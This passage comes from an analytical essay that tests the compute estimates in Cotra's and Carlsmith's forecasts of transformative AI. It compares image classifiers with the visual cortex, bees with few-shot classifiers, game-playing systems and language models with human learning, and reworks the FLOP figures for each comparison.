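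If V1 also does all this, CoAtNet-7 replaces only part of it, and the estimate of 8e15 is too low. The comparison also errs in the other direction, because V1 does not recognise objects by itself. The author left out the later areas that do most of the recognition, to be conservative. Including them would treat the network as equivalent to a larger part of the brain and lower the estimate.

### Whether equal accuracy means an equal task

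Carlsmith's human score came from a single person. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, used a stronger benchmark, which allows for pictures that contain several objects and for which five people labelled most of ImageNet's test pictures in a year-long experiment. The team tested hundreds of networks from the previous decade. Of these, 111 (30%) scored within the human range and four scored above it, so by this measure machines had matched people at classifying photographs.

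The team then checked whether the accurate networks worked like a visual system. They measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best explained about half of the variation. Beyond that point, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people, predicted the responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

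Linsley and colleagues also tested whether networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. They had volunteers playing an online game highlight the parts that helped them identify an object, then compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best was only moderately accurate, and it accounted for about half of the variation in what people highlighted. More accurate networks relied more on things people ignore, such as background textures and watermarks.

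*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) disputes part of this. It reports that fit to brain recordings keeps rising with accuracy even among the most accurate networks, though the gains shrink. The two analyses used different collections of networks, which may explain the conflict. Neither found that the best classifiers closely matched the visual cortex.

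Some correction is justified even if, as Carlsmith says, a network need not make the same mistakes as people to count as human-level, provided that it performs as well. Equal accuracy on ImageNet is not equal performance at recognising objects, because a network can score well on ImageNet with cues that fail elsewhere. When Barbu and colleagues tested classifiers in 2019 on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed from odd angles and in unusual places, performance fell by 40% to 45%. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks beat people by more than five percentage points on ordinary pictures shown for a fifth of a second, but that people generally did better once the pictures were distorted.

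It is less clear how much of that correction has to be computation. BiT-L, which takes about 100 times as much compute to run as EfficientNet-B2, recovered much of the loss on ObjectNet, so size helps. But among the more accurate networks that Linsley and colleagues tested, neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers explained how well a network predicted neurons' responses. When the team trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, the networks predicted those responses better. Their reactions to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake, also became more like people's. This kind of training does not increase the FLOP a network uses per image.

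Even networks that resist such attacks may not categorize images as humans do, according to the 2026 paper *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. If the remaining differences come mainly from what networks learn, Carlsmith's correction factor of 1,000 is too large for the runtime multiplier, and the extra compute should be counted in training instead.

### How much of the visual cortex a classifier replaces

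Even with better classifiers, we would not know what share of the visual cortex to compare them with. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), Storrs, a vision scientist, told Carlsmith that it is hard to say how much of the visual system's task an image-recognition network captures. In her view, naming the main object in a picture is a tiny part of what the system can do.

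Broader vision tasks can require much more compute. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in one picture, uses 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. It still handles only still pictures. A classifier that runs ten times a second processes each frame separately, so its FLOP count doesn't include tracking moving objects. V1, by contrast, fills in missing stages of a movement, and in mice its activity also reflects what the animal's body is doing.

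Carlsmith makes one attempt to measure the share of the visual cortex's work that image classifiers do. In the monkey recordings by Cadena and colleagues, the picture on the screen substantially affected only about half of the V1 neurons. In those neurons it explained about 28% of the variation in spiking, and a model based on a classifier could predict about half of that. Multiplying the three figures gives 7%, near the top of his range. But predicting 7% of a region's activity doesn't mean doing 7% of its work. Carlsmith suspects that the question may have no answer, and compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

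Running the calculation backwards avoids having to assume what share of the visual cortex recognises objects. If the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s with 1e11 neurons, each neuron accounts for 1e4 FLOP/s, and EfficientNet-B2 at ten images a second uses as much computation as a million neurons. If machine learning is 100 times less efficient than the brain, as Cotra assumes, 10,000 neurons could do the network's job. A correction of 100 for human-level recognition raises this to a million neurons, about as many as in a honeybee's whole brain and at most a thousandth of the human visual cortex. If recognising objects takes up more of the visual cortex than that, the efficiency factor should be below 100 or the correction should be larger.

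## Honeybees and few-shot image classifiers

Cotra compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. Her impression was that the vision models of 2020 were about as capable as honeybees at visual tasks, which suggested to her that her estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model was not wildly wrong. If training took ten orders of magnitude more computation than she had estimated, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near as capable as fruit flies, whose brains are about 100 times smaller than a bee's, and if it took ten orders of magnitude less, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. Karnofsky suggests repeating the comparison as models grow. If models seem more capable than animals with brains of a similar size, that would suggest the forecast overestimates how large a model is needed.

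### What the insect check assumes

Cotra confirmed to a reader that the check takes her rule for training compute as given and tests only whether the model size could be far off. Under that rule, training compute grows as the 1.8th power of model size, so a difference of ten orders of magnitude in training compute corresponds to about 5.6 in model size, a factor of 360,000. A brain that much smaller than a bee's would do about 4e4 FLOP/s, not far from the 1e4 that Cotra assigns to a nematode, and one that much larger would do about 5e15, more than her central figure for a person. The check therefore rules out errors so large that a bee-sized model would be comparable to a worm or a human. An error of two or three orders of magnitude in model size would be much harder to notice from a general impression of how clever models and insects seem.

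The check also provides no evidence about the horizon length. An image classifier gets feedback on every picture, so its success doesn't show how much compute it would take to train a model that gets feedback only after a subjective day or year. The check rests on the assumption that machine learning compares about as well with a bee's brain as with a person's.

### Bees in a maze

In *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021), Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, compared bees with machines on few-shot image classification. In these tasks, a learner sees only a few examples of each category before it has to sort new pictures. A five-way one-shot task, for instance, has five categories and one example of each. Shor argues that a transformative model might have to learn new jobs quickly, and that learning a new category quickly is a small case of this. Shor admits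 that this argument is not very strong and chose the tasks mainly because researchers had tested both bees and machines on them.

Bees can learn some hard visual tasks. In experiments that Shor reviewed, they distinguished Monet's paintings from Picasso's, recognised photographs of particular human faces, and sorted abstract shapes by symmetry with about 85% accuracy. For the comparison, Shor chose an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004, because its pictures were the most like those in machine learning tests.

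Zhang's team used a maze with three chambers. A bee saw a sample picture on entering, flew through a hole in it, and then looked through a transparent wall at four more pictures. A tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. In training, the four choices were always the same star-shaped flower, round flower, plant stem and landscape, and the bee had to find an exact copy of the sample. Each bee made about 80 rewarded visits over three days. The team kept moving the pictures so the bees could not memorise a position, and ran a control with identical pictures to rule out smell.

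The team then replaced the four choices with new pictures, and the bee had to pick the one from the same category as the sample. The bees landed first on the right picture about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, although nobody had trained them to match categories. They had done no better at finding exact copies of the sample. Shor thinks poor eyesight limited their accuracy in both tests. A bee's eye resolves roughly 100 by 100 pixels, and each picture filled only part of the view, so the bee saw it at about 20 by 20.

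### The machine and the first sum

*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) describes the machine-learning system in this comparison. A 12-layer network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier uses to separate the categories. The team tested the system on CIFAR-FS, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. After training on 80 of the categories, it got 72.8% right on five-way one-shot tasks drawn from the other 20. Shor estimates that the bees' 60% with four choices is equivalent to about 55% with five. The systems on Shor's list of published results scored between 70% and 90%, and this one was the closest to the bees.

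Shor had no published figure for the network's computation, and so started from ResNet-18, a similar network with 18 layers, and scaled its computation down by the number of layers and pixels. The result is about 2e7 FLOP per picture.

For the bee, Shor applies Carlsmith's method to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses:

- Synapses: 1e9 × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3e9 FLOP/s
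- Firing decisions: 1e6 neurons × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e10 FLOP/s
- Whole brain: 1.3e10 FLOP/s
- The mushroom bodies, a pair of structures involved in vision and learning that hold a third of the neurons: 4e9 FLOP/s
- One choice, at five seconds: 2e10 FLOP

On these figures, the machine needs 1,000 times less computation than the bee. Cotra's efficiency factor of 100 implies that the machine needs 100 times more, so the two estimates differ by five orders of magnitude.

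### Reworking the sum

Lee and colleagues give the width of every layer, and counting the operations directly from these widths gives about 1e9 FLOP per picture, 50 times Shor's estimate. Shor's scaling from ResNet-18 fails for several reasons. His starting figure is about half of what Li, Yamauchi and colleagues measured for the same network in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026), after adjusting for picture size. ResNet-18 also shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height before most of its computation, while the 12-layer network starts at full size. *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022) reports that the 12-layer network has 12.4 million parameters and ResNet-18 has 11.2 million, so the network with fewer layers is not smaller.

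This correction alone would cut the machine's advantage from 1,000 to about 20. But the 12-layer network is also much more accurate than the bees. Lee and colleagues list an older system, a prototypical network, which compares each new picture with the average of the examples in each category. With a few layers of 64 filters each, it scored 55.5% on the same test, almost the same as Shor's figure for the bees. If it has the usual design, with small filters and a picture whose width halves after each layer, it needs about 3e7 FLOP per picture. Shor's figure for the machine is therefore about right for a network as accurate as a bee, but too low for the 12-layer network.

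A bee also has to look at five pictures, the sample and four choices, while Shor counts the machine's computation for only one. Counting five for the machine raises its total to 1.4e8 FLOP and lowers the ratio to 140. The table shows this and the effect of changing the assumptions about the bee.

| Assumptions | Bee FLOP | Machine FLOP | Bee ÷ machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's figures | 2e10 | 2e7 | 1,000 |
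| 12-layer network, counted directly | 2e10 | 1e9 | 20 |
| Smaller network, about as accurate as bees | 2e10 | 3e7 | 700 |
| Smaller network, five pictures | 2e10 | 1.4e8 | 140 |
| The same, but the bee takes half a second | 2e9 | 1.4e8 | 14 |
| The same, five seconds, Carlsmith's lowest values | 3e8 | 1.4e8 | 2 |
| The same, five seconds, Carlsmith's highest values | 2e12 | 1.4e8 | 13,000 |

The largest uncertainty is how much computation a bee's neurons do, which can change the result by nearly four orders of magnitude. Most of Shor's total comes from firing decisions, and Carlsmith could narrow the computation they require only to a range of four orders of magnitude. Shor also assumes that a bee's neurons fire as often as a person's, though they may fire faster.

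*The case for emulating insect brains* (Logan Thrasher Collins, 2018) separately puts a honeybee's brain at 1e10 FLOP/s, very close to Shor's figure. It also gives 1.2e16 FLOP/s for a simulation with detailed models of each neuron, but gets this by multiplying the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron by the FLOP/s of the whole network. Multiplying by the number of neurons instead gives 1.2e12 FLOP/s, which matches the top of the range from Carlsmith's values.

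The five-second figure is close to a guess. About ten bees visited the maze twice each in ten minutes, or one visit every 30 seconds. Bees spend much of a visit flying and crawling, and Shor assumed that the choice itself took a sixth of the time. If a bee needed a tenth of a second per picture, the speed Carlsmith assumes for people, five pictures would take half a second and the ratio would fall to 14.

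### What else the bee's brain is doing

Shor thinks the comparison is most unfair to bees because the same brain does many other things. AI Impacts has collected experiments in which bees did things the 12-layer network can't. They chose the picture with one more or one fewer shape about 65% of the time, and transferred the idea of "same" from smells to colours with 70% to 80% accuracy. In another experiment, two bees out of 110 worked out unaided how to pull a string to reach sugar water. Some of the number results are controversial because bees might be responding to visual patterns that correlate with number, but new work described in Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* supports the view that bees do process number.

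The size of the correction depends on how much of the mushroom bodies the task uses. If it uses between 0.3% and 10%, the shares that Carlsmith tried for the human visual cortex, the bee's figure falls by a factor of 10 to 300. Starting from the reworked ratio of 140, the bee would then use between half and 14 times as much computation as the machine. A smaller error runs in the other direction. The machine's total includes the early stages of vision, but Shor leaves out the optic lobes, where a bee largely carries out those stages. Counting the entire brain would triple the bee's figure.

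### Ability, motivation and practice

The network trained only on few-shot classification, whereas the bees had learned only to find exact copies and had not evolved to solve mazes. Their 60% accuracy may therefore understate what they can see. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but sometimes want to do something else. The results are compatible with this, since the bees did no better on exact copies, and one of the two bees that Zhang's team reported individually got 85% right on the newest set of pictures.

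If the bees' true ability is closer to 72% than to 55%, the fair comparison is with the 12-layer network, which takes about 37 times as much computation per picture as the smaller one. This objection probably changes the comparison by at most that factor, because extra computation explains only part of the larger network's lead. Lee and colleagues found that, on a related test, the 12-layer network did about as well as a small four-layer one when trained without techniques to stop it memorising its training pictures. Another commenter pointed out that engineers can often cut a network's computation tenfold with little loss of accuracy, by using less precise numbers or dropping connections that hardly matter. Nobody had tried to minimise the computation either network used.

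Bees also need far less practice. Lee and colleagues trained their best system on about 21,000 tasks with 30 test pictures each. That is 630,000 choices, nearly 8,000 times the 80 rewarded visits each bee made. However, a bee starts with a visual system shaped by evolution and experience of real flowers, while the network starts from random settings. This difference belongs in the lifetime multiplier, not the runtime one.

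A third commenter argued that Shor should have compared training, which takes most of a machine's computation. Each training task contained 55 pictures, so the network processed about 1.2 million. Learning from a picture takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, which brings the total to about 3.5e15 FLOP. A worker bee's brain, running at 1.3e10 FLOP/s for six weeks of adult life, performs about 5e16 FLOP, so training the network took less than a tenth of the computation of a bee's life. But the bee also learned to navigate and forage in that time, so this ratio is a very loose lower bound on how much computation a network would need, relative to a bee, to learn the same range of skills.

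### Shah's correction

Shor first applied the factor of 1,000 directly to Carlsmith's range for the human brain, which gives 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a transformative model. Using this range in Cotra's model brings the median forecast forward by about 15 years, though Shor advised readers to change their forecasts by much less.

Shah objected to the direct substitution because a specialised program should do better than an animal, whose brain also has to detect movement, judge depth and cope with unfamiliar kinds of picture. A transformative model would also be more specialised than a person, so part of the advantage should carry over. But Shah expected the most important jobs to require a broad understanding of the world, so the model would be much less specialised than an image classifier. Shah's "rough guess" was to divide the factor of 1,000 by about 50, which means a transformative model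 would need about a twentieth as much computation as the brain.

That is a runtime multiplier of 0.05, compared with Cotra's 10. It is near the bottom of her range and would reduce training compute in the neural network anchors by a factor of about 14,000. Shah's figure already allows for a job that does not need a whole brain, so a forecaster should not apply Cotra's tenfold discount again. Without that discount, the efficiency factor is 0.5, meaning that machine learning is about twice as efficient as the brain.

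Shah gives no calculation for the 50, but it falls near the middle of the 10 to 300 implied by Carlsmith's shares. The 1,000 is the weaker figure. Dividing the reworked ratio of 140 by 50 leaves about 3, for a runtime multiplier of roughly 0.3. Carlsmith's middle assumptions about the visual cortex give the same value, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations rely on his costs per neuron and on guesses about how much of a brain does a task.

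Shor concluded that the result somewhat supports Cotra's approach, because a gap of three orders of magnitude is comparable to the uncertainty in the brain estimates. This standard is lenient, because converting model size into training compute widens the gap.

*Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (2024) takes the opposite view, arguing that a bee outperforms transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in computation, energy and training time, because each part of its brain exploits regularities in the information it handles. GPT-3 does use about 200 times as much computation per subjective second as a bee's brain. But GPT-3 could not fly a bee to a flower and back, and a bee cannot write, so the ratio compares the computation used for different jobs. One of Shor's commenters proposed the better test of seeing how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could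 reproduce in a drone by combining existing programs. The computation used by such a system would cover the abilities that a single classifier leaves out.

### Networks built from a fly's wiring

Neuroscientists have since mapped the 139,255 neurons and about 54.5 million synapses of an adult fruit fly's brain. Researchers can use this map to test the brain's evolved wiring on machine-learning tasks without guessing which part of the brain performs them.

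*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) tested a network with the fly's exact connections on pictures passed through a model of the fly's eye. Training could weaken a connection or reverse its effect, but could not add one or make it stronger than its number of synapses allowed. The network distinguished blue circles from yellow ones almost perfectly, but circles from stars only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy at identifying which of two colours had more dots rose from 64% when one colour had 1.5 times as many to 85% when it had five times as many.

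The team then scrambled the wiring. Networks with random connections did better than the fly's, reaching 70% on circles and stars, but would need much more wire in a real brain. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is the most accurate for the amount of wire it uses. But random networks still did better after the team removed enough of their connections to match the fly's total length of wire. The fly's wiring outperformed only the networks that also kept its mix of short and long connections.

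The pruned networks had fewer synapses than the fly and were still more accurate. Longer connections in a brain use more energy and are harder to grow, but their length doesn't affect a FLOP count. Evolution may therefore have produced designs that use little wiring but more operations than necessary, which would make brains easier to match in FLOP than their energy efficiency suggests. The evidence for this is thin, because the model passes signals forward only three times, leaves out most of what real neurons do, and was tested on shapes that flies don't need to recognise.

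Li and colleagues built a trainable network with general features of the fly's visual system, such as separate pathways for brightening and darkening and connections that loop back. On ImageNet, a large version's first guess was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for ResNet-18. The fly-based network had about a third as many parameters as ResNet-18 but used four times as many operations (1.5e10 FLOP per picture compared with 3.6e9). On chest X-rays, a smaller version was slightly more accurate than ResNet-18, with fewer parameters and about a third of the operations. Under Cotra's data rule, a network with fewer parameters needs fewer examples, so a design of this kind could take more computation to run and still take less to train.

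Other groups have trained networks with a fly's wiring on tasks that flies don't face, with no clear sign that the wiring itself helps. *Biological Processing Units* (2025) used the wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, and kept the animal's connection strengths. The network matched or beat ordinary networks with similar numbers of parameters. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes the evidence on the wiring's value as mixed, and notes that good performance alone cannot show that the arrangement of connections matters. If evolution's designs used operations 100 times more efficiently than human ones, as Cotra's efficiency factor assumes, one might expect copying the connections to give a large and consistent advantage. The advantage could still lie in what these models omit, such as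 the timing of signals and how synapses change as the animal learns.

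## Game-playing systems and human practice

Games make it easier to compare how machines and people learn, because developers record how much a system played in training and anyone can estimate an expert's hours of practice. Cotra uses two systems in her case for a large lifetime multiplier. She counts 10,000 human lifetimes of experience for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, and 200 for OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the team video game Dota 2. Both relied on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens the choices that lead to wins.

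### What the systems needed

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system from 2017, learned the board game Go entirely by playing itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, in which its network evaluated positions that the game might reach. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves that these simulations had favoured. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two training runs. In the first, the system trained for three days and 4.9 million games, then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. In the second, a network twice as deep trained for 40 days and 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

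The larger network uses about 3.4e10 FLOP to evaluate a position. At 150 moves a game and 1,600 evaluations per move, playing the 29 million training games takes about 2.4e23 FLOP. Adjusting the network's parameters added less than 1% to this.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes per game. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. The team then trained 12 agents against each other for 44 days. Three were the main agents, one for each StarCraft race, and the other nine looked for weaknesses to exploit. The main agents finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

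Each agent trained on 32 TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors. If each TPU ran at a third of its peak of 4.2e14 FLOP/s, the 12 agents used 2e23 FLOP, about twice Cotra's rounded figure of 1e23. Each agent learned from 50,000 steps a second but used every step twice, so 25,000 were new. At an average of 0.37 seconds of play per step, each agent played for about 1,100 years, and all 12 played for 13,000. This is consistent with DeepMind's description of an earlier version, quoted by bit-tech, whose agents played up to 200 years each in 14 days on half as many TPUs. Scaled to the later version's hardware and training time, that is about 1,300 years per agent.

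OpenAI Five used five copies of one network to control a team of five characters. It beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. OpenAI (2019) put its experience at about 45,000 years of play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives enough detail to check that figure. Training made about 7 million updates, each using one to three million steps of 0.133 seconds, which implies 30,000 to 90,000 years.

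The same team reports 770 petaflop/s-days of training computation. One petaflop/s-day is 1e15 FLOP/s for a day, so the total is 6.7e22 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's figure. This total covers only the updates to the network. About the same number of graphics chips ran the network during games as computed the updates, so a total comparable with the AlphaGo Zero estimate might be twice as high.

OpenAI spent much of this computation on a system it kept changing. The game's rules and the network's design changed more than 20 times in ten months, and the team carried the trained network over each time. The team then trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final design. Rerun needed only 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

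| System | Play in training | Training FLOP | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million games | 2e22 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million games | 2e23 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaStar | 13,000 years | 2e23 | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 7e22 | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| Rerun | About 9,000 years | 1e22 | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

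(Rerun's years of play assume the same ratio of play to computation as OpenAI Five.)

### Checking Cotra's lifetimes

At Cotra's 32 years per lifetime, AlphaStar's 12 agents had about 420 lifetimes of experience and OpenAI Five had about 1,400. Her own figures are 24 times higher for AlphaStar and seven times lower for OpenAI Five.

No single way of counting reproduces both of Cotra's figures. Counting every AlphaStar step as a full subjective second, and reused steps twice, raises its total only to about 2,300 lifetimes. Rerun had about 280 lifetimes, which is close to 200, but 200 is Cotra's figure for OpenAI Five. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) counts the five heroes separately, so 180 years of play a day becomes 900. OpenAI Five's total would then be about 7,000 lifetimes, even further from 200. Cotra's two figures would fit the developers'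 numbers better if they were swapped, though this may be a coincidence.

A "lifetime" can also mean a career of practice. In *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, a news report from 2018, OpenAI's Greg Brockman assumes that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional Dota player. At the midpoint of 16,000 hours per career, AlphaStar had about 7,000 careers of experience and OpenAI Five about 25,000.

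The corrected counts weaken one of Cotra's reasons for a large multiplier. If the top of her range of experience is OpenAI Five's 1,400 lifetimes instead of 10,000, the implied lifetime multiplier is 1,000 to 14,000 instead of 1,000 to 100,000. Her median is still at the bottom of that range.

In Go, too, machines have trained on far more games than human professionals play. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, assume that a professional plays about five games a day. At that rate, a professional would need nearly 16,000 years to play the 29 million games AlphaGo Zero played in training.

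### A professional's practice in FLOP

The comparison looks very different in FLOP. Take a Dota professional with 16,000 hours of practice and a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s = 5.8e22 FLOP

OpenAI Five's training took 6.7e22 FLOP, 1.2 times the human figure. But the professional came to Dota already able to see, plan, read instructions and work with a team, whereas the network started from random settings. Including the professional's whole upbringing raises the human figure to the lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP and lowers the ratio to 0.07. The table uses the same human figures for the other systems, on the assumption that experts in Go and StarCraft practise for about as long.

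| System | Machine ÷ practice alone | Machine ÷ whole upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 | 0.2 |
| AlphaStar | 4 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI Five | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Rerun | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Including the upbringing lowers every ratio by a factor of 17. Practice alone leaves out earlier learning the player relies on, while the whole upbringing includes years of learning unrelated to the game, so a fair figure lies between the two. Using either end of Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute would raise or lower every ratio by a factor of 100. OpenAI Five replaced a team of five people, and counting all five players' practice would lower its practice-only ratio from 1.2 to 0.2.

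Game-playing systems could train on thousands of years of play and still use no more computation than a person because their networks are so small. AlphaStar's training used about 5e11 FLOP per second of play, 1/2,000 of the brain's rate. The long training runs also took the systems well past human level. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and roughly 1e22 FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used in the 40-day run.

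The systems also needed little computation to play. Each AlphaStar agent played its ranked matches on one consumer graphics card, which performs around 1e13 FLOP/s, or 1% of the figure for the brain. But AlphaStar and OpenAI Five received the state of the game as lists of numbers, so they never had to interpret a screen. Berner and colleagues estimate that drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation their project needed many times. A player's brain also does much else while playing, so these ratios overstate the machines' efficiency for the same reasons as the comparison with bees.

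### Learning Atari games in two hours

The large gap in experience is not a fixed property of machine learning. In 2021, Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learned Atari video games from two hours of play each. They tested it on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which a learner may make 100,000 decisions per game. Scores are relative to a human tester who also had two hours to get used to each game:

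score = (learner − random play) / (human − random play)

EfficientZero's average score was 194% of the human level and its median was 109%. DQN, an earlier system from DeepMind, had an average of 220% and a median of 96% after 925 hours of play per game, nearly 500 times as much as EfficientZero had.

EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. Breakout, where it scored over 14 times the human level, raised its average a lot. Without that game, the average would be about 145%. In Private Eye, which requires exploration, it scored 97 points to the human's 69,571. The games are also deterministic, as *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) points out, so a sequence of actions that works once will work again.

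EfficientZero learns a model of the game that predicts what each action will lead to, and uses it to search ahead before acting. Most of its improvement over earlier methods came from training the model to predict the network's internal representation of the next screen. Score and outcome signals alone give the model very little to learn from, whereas each new screen supplies hundreds of numbers. Without this step, the average score fell to 88% and the median to 34%. EfficientZero also searches again from old positions using its latest network, which keeps old experience useful but doubles the computation for that part of training.

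### Spending computation to save data

Recent results suggest that much of the saving in data still depends on extra computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor that also searches before every action, as the best system on Atari 100k. Many newer systems skip the search and practise inside a learned model of the game. One of the strongest, *DyMoDreamer* (2025), averages 157%, but its median of 71% is well below the median of 109% that EfficientZero reached four years earlier.

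Systems trained on the same two hours of play can use very different amounts of computation. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) timed two systems on the same kind of graphics card, an RTX 3090. DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours per game, while DIAMOND, which generates future screens with the technique behind many AI image generators, took 145 to 150 hours. The table converts these times into FLOP, assuming that the card runs at a third of its peak speed. The DQN figure is based on the size of its network, which uses about 2e7 FLOP per screen, and its 12.5 million training updates.

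| Learner | Play per game | Average score | Median score | Training FLOP per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 925 hours | 220% | 96% | 3e16 |
| DreamerV3 | 2 hours | 125% | 49% | 2e17 |
| DIAMOND | 2 hours | 146% | 37% | 6e18 |
| Person | 2 hours | 100% | 100% | 7e18 |

DreamerV3 needed hundreds of times less play than DQN, but it used about six times as much computation and scored lower. DIAMOND used 35 times as much computation as DreamerV3 and got a higher average score but a lower median, so extra computation does not reliably improve results. A system that learned from as little data as people do would therefore not lower the lifetime multiplier if it used correspondingly more computation for each second of experience.

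DIAMOND's training used about as much computation as a brain performs in two hours. Including the person's upbringing would multiply the human figure by about 140,000, compared with only 17 for the Dota professional. The faster people learn a game, the more they must rely on what they already know, so their practice time is a worse measure of the computation behind their skill.

Developers of the earlier systems had little reason to limit their use of data, since they could simulate as many games as they could afford. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that using each step of play two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, so OpenAI Five used each step about once. It played 45,000 years of Dota partly because simulated games were cheap. A model learning to run a company could not practice for thousands of years in a realistic simulation, so it would have to learn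 more from each example, as EfficientZero does.

### From one game to a general model

The ratios of machine to human computation here are all far below Cotra's lifetime multiplier of 1,000, but each system learned only one game at a time. Her median of 1e27 FLOP is enough for about 5,000 training runs the size of AlphaStar's. Whether that is too much depends on how much of what a model learns on one task helps it with others.

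Dota gives mixed evidence on how much learning is shared between heroes. OpenAI Five played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules determined which items it bought. According to OpenAI, going from 5 heroes to 18 hardly slowed training. When the pool was expanded to 25, several weeks of further training brought play with the new heroes to about the level of the top 5% of players, which was too low for the match against the champions. OpenAI did not find out whether the network was too small or needed more training time.

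*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model that learned 26 Atari games and averaged 110% of the human score, after about 3.5 hours of training per game on RTX 4090 graphics cards. STORM, an earlier system, averaged 114% in the same team's tests. The shared model needed about half as much storage, so learning many games together saved parameters. But the scores give no evidence that learning one game made the others easier, whereas a person who has played 25 video games would expect that experience to help with the next one.

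EfficientZero bears more directly on Cotra's 2e25 FLOP example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She thought existing models' failure to learn complex games within minutes was evidence that much less compute would not be enough. A year later, EfficientZero did as well as people with two hours of practice on about half the Atari games, without any prior training. This weakens her example for simple games but leaves open what it would take to learn a complicated new game in an hour, which people do by drawing on experience that EfficientZero lacks.

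Game systems also offer some evidence about the horizon length. AlphaStar has 139 million parameters, so it should need about 5.6e9 data points under Cotra's data rule. Dividing one agent's 3.5e10 seconds of play by that number gives a horizon of about six seconds. The same calculation gives about four minutes for OpenAI Five and 45 seconds for Rerun. StarCraft games last about ten minutes and Dota games about 45 minutes, so if her rule holds, the systems learned as though they got useful feedback well before the end of a game. The trainers helped by rewarding intermediate steps, such as collecting resources in Dota or following a human player's opening in StarCraft. This favours Cotra's short-horizon anchor over the longer ones for jobs with similar early signs of success.

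## Language models compared with a brain

Language models are much closer than AlphaStar or EfficientZero to the "virtual human" whose computation Cotra wanted to estimate, because a single model can draft a contract, debug a program and answer questions about chemistry. Some developers also publish enough detail to count their models' operations, so language models offer the most direct test of both multipliers.

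### GPT-3's hundred lifetimes

A person reading about three tokens a second would need 1e11 seconds to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. Cotra divides this by the 1e9 seconds of an upbringing to get her figure of 100 lifetimes.

This calculation treats a lifetime as 32 years of reading without sleep, and other ways of counting give very different answers. Cannell estimates that an adult has taken in about a billion tokens of language from all sources, which would make GPT-3's training text equal to 300 lifetimes of language. But he also estimates that the eyes send the brain about 1e7 bits a second, or 1e16 bits by the age of 30. At ten bits per token, GPT-3's training text held only 3e12 bits, about 1/3,000 of what a person sees by that age. Counting bits probably overstates the machine's efficiency relative to the brain, because people blind from birth learn to write and reason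 without visual information.

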